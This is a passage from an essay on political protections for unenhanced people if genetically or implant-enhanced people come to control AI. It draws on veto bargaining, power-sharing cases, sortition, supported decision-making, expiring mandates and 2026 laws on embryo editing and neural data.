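The enhanced members propose to give everyone else 11 units and keep 89. The others can veto this, but they would then get only the 10 units the old contract gives them, so they accept. Each bloc has half the power by the Banzhaf index, but the enhanced bloc gets about eight times as much as the other. If the old contract had given everyone else 50 units, the enhanced members would have had to offer at least 50.

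The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of bargain in the late 1970s, and studied it in Oregon's school districts. A district proposed a budget, and if voters rejected it, spending fell back to an old legal limit. In some districts that limit was too low to keep the schools open, so rejecting the budget meant closing them.

Whoever controls the agenda can also combine proposals. The enhanced members might put a new cancer treatment and a ten-year extension of their own powers into one bill, so that anyone who opposed the extension would have to vote against the treatment. If the AI systems already favour them, they could also keep their advantage by proposing nothing, which would leave unenhanced people with nothing to veto.

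A veto therefore gives little protection without three further rules. Unenhanced members must be able to put proposals to a vote themselves, each vote must cover one subject, and the outcome of a deadlock must be acceptable to them. The third rule is the hardest to secure. If only enhanced people can run the power stations, a deadlock may cause a blackout, regardless of the rules for dividing resources.

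### Power-sharing between communities

Several countries have tried to stop one community from ruling another. The political scientist Arend Lijphart developed the best-known theory of how they do it by studying the Netherlands. For much of the twentieth century, Catholics, Protestants and secular groups there had separate schools, newspapers and trade unions but governed together peacefully. Lijphart identified four devices: a coalition government that includes every large community, a veto for each community over its vital interests, seats and public jobs in proportion to its numbers, and self-government in matters such as schooling.

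Power-sharing has a mixed record. Switzerland and Belgium have stayed peaceful, although Belgium once went 541 days without a full government. In Cyprus, the power-sharing constitution of 1960 broke down after three years. Northern Ireland's agreement of 1998 helped end three decades of violence, but its power-sharing institutions did not function for more than a third of their first 25 years, usually because a large party had walked out.

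Groups also use vetoes for purposes the vetoes weren't meant to serve. In Northern Ireland, 30 of the Assembly's 108 members could demand that a measure win the support of both unionists and nationalists. The rule was meant to protect each community from the other. In 2015 a majority voted for same-sex marriage, but unionist members used the rule to block it.

Fixed shares of seats can stay in place after the population has changed. Lebanon gave Christians six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims, based on a 1932 census. It has never held another census, partly because the result might upset the balance. Muslims got an equal number of seats only in the settlement that ended the 1975–1990 civil war. Fixed categories also leave people out. Bosnia reserves its three-member presidency for a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this discriminated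 against two citizens, one Roma and one Jewish, who could not stand for election.

Reserving seats for enhanced and unenhanced people would create three problems. Someone would have to decide whether a woman whose parents chose her from ten embryos, and who may have gained 5 IQ points, counts as enhanced. The state would need a register of people's genes and implants, which a later government could use against either group. And politicians who owed their seats to the division would have a reason to preserve it, as the political scientist Donald Horowitz has argued about ethnic power-sharing.

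Conditions for power-sharing would also be less favourable than in the Netherlands. Lijphart thought it worked best where no community had a majority, but nine-tenths of people would be unenhanced. In the countries he studied, each community had leaders as able as the others' and could make the country ungovernable if its partners cheated. If AI did most of the work, unenhanced people might not have that power.

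Drawing members by lot would avoid the register, because nobody would have to say whether they are enhanced. If a tenth of the population is enhanced, a chamber of 100 people chosen at random will have about ten enhanced members, and the chance that it has 20 or more is about 1 in 500. Ireland has used a similar method for hard questions. An assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens, chaired by a judge, recommended changing the country's abortion law, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. A chamber like this could hold the veto, though its members would be new to the subject and might depend heavily on whoever briefed them.

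Mixed bodies can also fail less obviously, by giving two sides equal seats but only one side the power to decide. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board. If the two sides disagree on a chair, the shareholders' side can choose one, and the chair has a second vote in a tie. On a board of 20, the shareholders' ten members can therefore win any vote if they vote together, which leaves the workers' ten with no power by Banzhaf's measure. The workers' members still get information and a chance to argue, which may be worth a good deal, but a council for AI could look just as balanced and give unenhanced members nothing more.

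Lijphart's fourth device, self-government, may be the most useful for unenhanced people. A region can keep its water supply, power stations and communications simple enough for its own people to run, even though nobody can divide a superintelligence between communities. Deadlock would then be much less frightening, so the veto would be more useful.

### Help with deciding

Under guardianship, a court appoints someone to make decisions for a disabled adult. Supported decision-making leaves the decisions with the disabled person, who chooses people to explain the options, help weigh them and help communicate the decision. In 2013, a Virginia court heard the case of Jenny Hatch, a 29-year-old woman with Down's syndrome whose guardians had placed her in a group home against her wishes. The judge let her live with friends she had chosen, and made them her guardians for only one year while they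 helped her make her own decisions. Peru, Colombia and Spain have since replaced much of their guardianship law with systems of support.

The United Nations convention on disability rights, which encouraged these reforms, requires safeguards to ensure that support respects the person's wishes, is free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, lasts as short a time as possible, and is regularly reviewed by an independent authority.

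The same safeguards would suit a parliament that had to supervise the commissioned team. Parliament would choose and pay its own enhanced advisers, and could dismiss them at any time. Anyone who ran AI systems or hoped to join the team would have a conflict of interest and could not be an adviser. The advisers would explain what each option would lead to, and parliament would decide.

In 2013, Nina Kohn and other American lawyers pointed out a weakness in the model. There was little evidence about how supported decisions were made in practice, and a supporter might manipulate the person while everyone believed that the person was deciding. Family and friends can sometimes notice manipulation because they understand the decision as well as the supporter does. Parliament would lack that check unless it hired rival advisers, who might have the same interests as the first ones. So although support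 is a better way to use enhanced people's knowledge than guardianship, it can't replace the power to refuse.

### Mandates that run out

A limited mandate defines what the controllers may do and for how long, and a revocable one lets the public end it early. Both suit the commissioned team because it has a definite job and an employer. The most important detail is whether the team's authority continues or lapses if nobody acts. A confused or divided parliament would leave the team in power if ending its authority required a majority vote, but would remove it if that authority lapsed every two years unless a majority renewed it.

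Renewal can become a habit. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency that could at first last only 12 days. Parliament extended it six times, so it lasted almost two years, and then put several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. Each extension may have been reasonable, because no legislator wanted to risk ending the emergency a week before another attack. Legislators who depended on the team to prevent a catastrophe would feel the same pressure.

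The public would also need a replacement ready, because without one it might not dare to use its right to dismiss the team. It could appoint two teams of 150 instead of one of 300, with separate offices, budgets and copies of the work. If it dismissed one, the other could carry on, and each would have some reason to report the other's mistakes. However, two smaller teams would probably make slower progress, and they might agree not to criticise each other.

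### Decisions that nobody can undo

People can correct a bad decision only if they still have the means to do so. A ban on irreversible decisions would, for example, forbid the controllers to release a system that nobody could shut down or to give any group permanent authority. It would protect future generations, who have no vote, as well as the present public.

The ban on irreversible decisions is hard to apply because refusing to act can also be irreversible. For example, people could die while parliament delays a life-saving system. Someone also has to decide what the ban covers, and if enhanced people do this, they could exempt their own plans by describing them as reversible.

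Many small steps may add up to one that nobody can undo. Suppose ordinary engineers can run all of a country's 100 power stations, and each year the government converts five of them to designs that only enhanced people can operate. It could reverse any single year's change, so a ban on irreversible changes never applies. After 20 years no ordinary station is left, and the engineers who knew how to run one have retired. A limit on the total would work better, such as a rule that ordinary engineers must always be able to run at least 40 of the 100.

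The commissioned team would have to be barred from ever taking an irreversible step on its own authority. An absolute ban on such steps would defeat the team's purpose, because switching on a superintelligence may be the irreversible step that the public hired the team to prepare.

### Open access to enhancement

If anyone can become enhanced, or have enhanced children, the people who control AI are at least not a closed caste. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues for wide access partly because a few people might otherwise capture the technology. He also argues that parents already use embryo screening to reduce their children's risk of disease, so society has a strong interest in making the same technology available to everybody once the expensive early stages are over. Costs should also fall, because the chemicals for editing an embryo are cheap and genetic data can be reused.

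Early users may gain a lasting lead even if the price of enhancement falls. Suppose a strong treatment costs $100,000 in 2045 and the price halves every five years. A family that can afford $1,000 would have to wait about 33 years, until 2078. When its child is 33, the first enhanced children will be 66 and will have had a whole career in which to take the senior posts, choose their successors and write the rules for AI. The later child may be just as clever, or cleverer if the methods have improved, but would join institutions that other people had designed. Regulation could also keep the price high if a company had to recover the cost of long safety trials and faced few competitors.

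A government could pay for everyone's enhancement from the start, which would remove most of enhanced people's lead within its own country but leave the gap between countries. Benson-Tilsen admits to having thought mainly about inequality within a single country, and hopes that openly published research will make it hard for one country to keep the technology to itself. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002), which proposes a treaty against heritable genetic changes, calls equal access "pie in the sky" in a world where fewer than a tenth of people could get modern medical care. The same footnote says that nobody should even discuss equal access until everyone can get that care. Access to medicine has improved since 2002, but rich countries still haven't paid for the whole world's basic health care, which is a reason to doubt that they would pay for its enhancement.

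Open access also makes other protections harder to enforce. Benson-Tilsen's essay *Genomic emancipation* argues for a positive right to enhancement. One commenter on it wants the technology to be cheap and widespread so that it doesn't create a genetic elite, but fears that nobody could then stop parents or dictators from choosing children for their obedience. Benson-Tilsen answers that personality is harder to change than intelligence and that most clinics would refuse such requests.

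A right to enhancement does little for people who refuse it. Benson-Tilsen's *The principle of genomic liberty* would give parents a right against the state to choose their children's genomes, including a "very strong" right not to intervene at all. The right not to intervene is meant as a political compromise, to assure people who find the technology abhorrent that nobody could force them to use it. It would protect them from coercion, but it would not give them a say over AI if everyone else chose enhancement.

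It may even weaken their position, because enhanced people could tell them that they had their chance, as Bognar's argument about refusal suggests. That would be false if the enhancement was genetic, because their parents made the choice. *The principle of genomic liberty* relies on children later testifying about their parents' choices, so that society can learn which ones were mistakes. An unenhanced 20-year-old could testify that her parents chose badly, and later parents might listen, but her testimony would not help her. She would need political protections that did not depend on what her parents had done.

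### The law in late 2026

Limiting enhancement is the only one of the seven protections that many countries have already adopted, though they did so for other reasons. A 2020 survey of national policies, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found that 75 of 96 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. Five of those 75 allowed exceptions, and none of the 96 explicitly permitted the practice.

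Several large countries have tightened their rules since. China amended Article 336 of its criminal code to cover implanting edited or cloned human embryos, as BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* reports. Japan's parliament passed a similar law on 17 July 2026. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026), offenders face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. The law also covers embryos made with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, which the strongest proposals for genetic enhancement depend on. It allows basic research into disease, but researchers must send the government their plans and wait 60 days before starting.

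The United States bans trials with edited embryos through the drug regulator's budget. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), in *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, describe the version in the 2027 spending bill, which passed the House of Representatives in June. Because the ban is part of a spending bill, it expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. Needing Parliament's permission every year keeps an army under control, but yearly renewal makes this protection fragile, because leaving it out of a single year's bill could end it.

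Companies are testing these limits. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, wants to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Three scientific and industry bodies have called for a ten-year moratorium because, they say, nobody has shown the technology to be safe, and ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeats that call. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for enforceable international rules.

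No worldwide treaty prohibits heritable editing, though 29 countries have ratified a European one, the Oviedo Convention. A treaty that Annas and colleagues drafted in 2002 would require countries to criminalize starting a pregnancy with a cloned or genetically modified embryo. It would allow no reservations, and a conference of member countries would oversee it. They also hoped to create two new international crimes. Anyone who wanted to go ahead with cloning or genetic modification would first have to get the law changed, so the burden of proof would fall on them rather than on the public.

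Annas and colleagues come closer to addressing political power than any existing law does. They argue that no scientist or company has the right to alter the human species, and that only a body representing everyone on the planet could decide to do so. They also fear that enhanced people might come to see everyone else as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that everyone else might attack first to prevent it. The prediction of genocide goes well beyond the evidence, since people with very different abilities already live together without killing each other, but the argument about who should decide doesn't depend on that prediction.

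A treaty would be hard to agree on and to enforce. Human cloning had almost no defenders when France and Germany proposed a worldwide ban, but countries disagreed about whether the ban should also cover cloning embryos for research. The *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (Center for Genetics and Society, 2003) describes how a committee of the United Nations General Assembly voted 80 to 79 in November 2003 to suspend the talks. In 2005 the Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration. Annas and colleagues also mention the biophysicist Gregory Stock's objection that every country would have an economic reason to break a ban and capture the market. That reason would be much stronger if enhanced researchers gave a country an advantage in AI.

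Rules for implants are newer and weaker. On 12 November 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that isn't legally binding. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* calls it the first attempt at a global framework. According to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*, it asks governments to protect mental privacy, prevent misuse by employers and sellers, and ensure fair access to treatments. It also warns of products that influence people's behaviour or make them dependent, which is a danger for the implant owners. A UNESCO brochure lists unequal access and human enhancement among the risks, but fair access to treatment would not give a healthy person a right to an enhancing implant.

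Some laws on neural data, meaning information recorded from the brain or nerves, do bind companies. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a maker of headsets that read brain signals, to delete a former senator's data. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws generally require companies to get people's consent or give people some control over the use of their data.

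Nearly all of this law protects safety or privacy. Bans on gene editing wouldn't apply to a team whose parents had used only embryo selection, because selection doesn't change any genes. Three thousand implant owners could agree to share their neural data with the manufacturer, comply with the privacy laws, and continue to control the world's AI systems.

There are partial exceptions. *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) says that governments also meant their bans to protect human rights and the equality of all people. The Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'* reports that China's guideline on clinical research would require broad social consensus as well as evidence of safety before any trial. But these rules still serve those aims only by preventing births. If a ban failed, or a clinic abroad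 ignored it, the law would not set out how enhanced and unenhanced people should share power.

If a ban on enhancement failed, a state could not fairly respond by taking rights away from enhanced people, who did not choose their genes. It would be fairer to limit what any one group may control, whether or not its members are enhanced.

### The smallest package for each case

The representative standard requires that the people in control be both answerable and replaceable. No single protection would achieve both, but none of the three cases needs all seven protections.

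A commissioned team would need to be appointed by a body supported by most countries, and those countries would need to contain most of the world's people. A single national parliament could hire the team, but the team's work would not then count as humanity's own. The team's mandate would lapse every two years unless the appointing body renewed it, and a second team would be ready to take over. The team could block any AI system, but it could not switch on a superintelligence until the second team had reported and the appointing body had approved twice, a year apart. Reserved seats and open access are unnecessary here, because the team would have no votes on the appointing body. That body would be the hardest part to create, as the vote on cloning suggests. It might also have to refuse a safe system because it couldn't tell that the system was safe.

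Unenhanced people need an equal vote, which nobody can take away, in electing a body whose powers over AI are listed in a treaty. They also need a chamber drawn by lot that can make proposals, block major changes and dismiss the people who run AI systems. They must be able to run enough of the power, water and communications to survive a deadlock, or the chamber might never dare to use its veto. There are good reasons to give everyone access to enhancement, and doing so would make enhanced people less of a caste, but it would not make them answerable to unenhanced people. Enhanced people would need some protection too, because a hostile majority could threaten their basic rights, but ordinary constitutional rights enforced by courts should be enough.

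The implant owners can't meet the standard while they steer AI as private individuals. The law would have to make control of the most powerful systems a public office, with an appointing body and a mandate that expires, like the commissioned team's. Each order would pass through equipment outside the implant that would record it and let other officials stop it. The manufacturer could not update an office-holder's implant until independent engineers had examined the change. A dismissed owner would keep the implant, which may feel like part of her, and lose only its connection to the systems she steered. If nobody could show that an owner's decisions were her own, the appointing body would have to give the job to someone without an implant, even if that person were slower.
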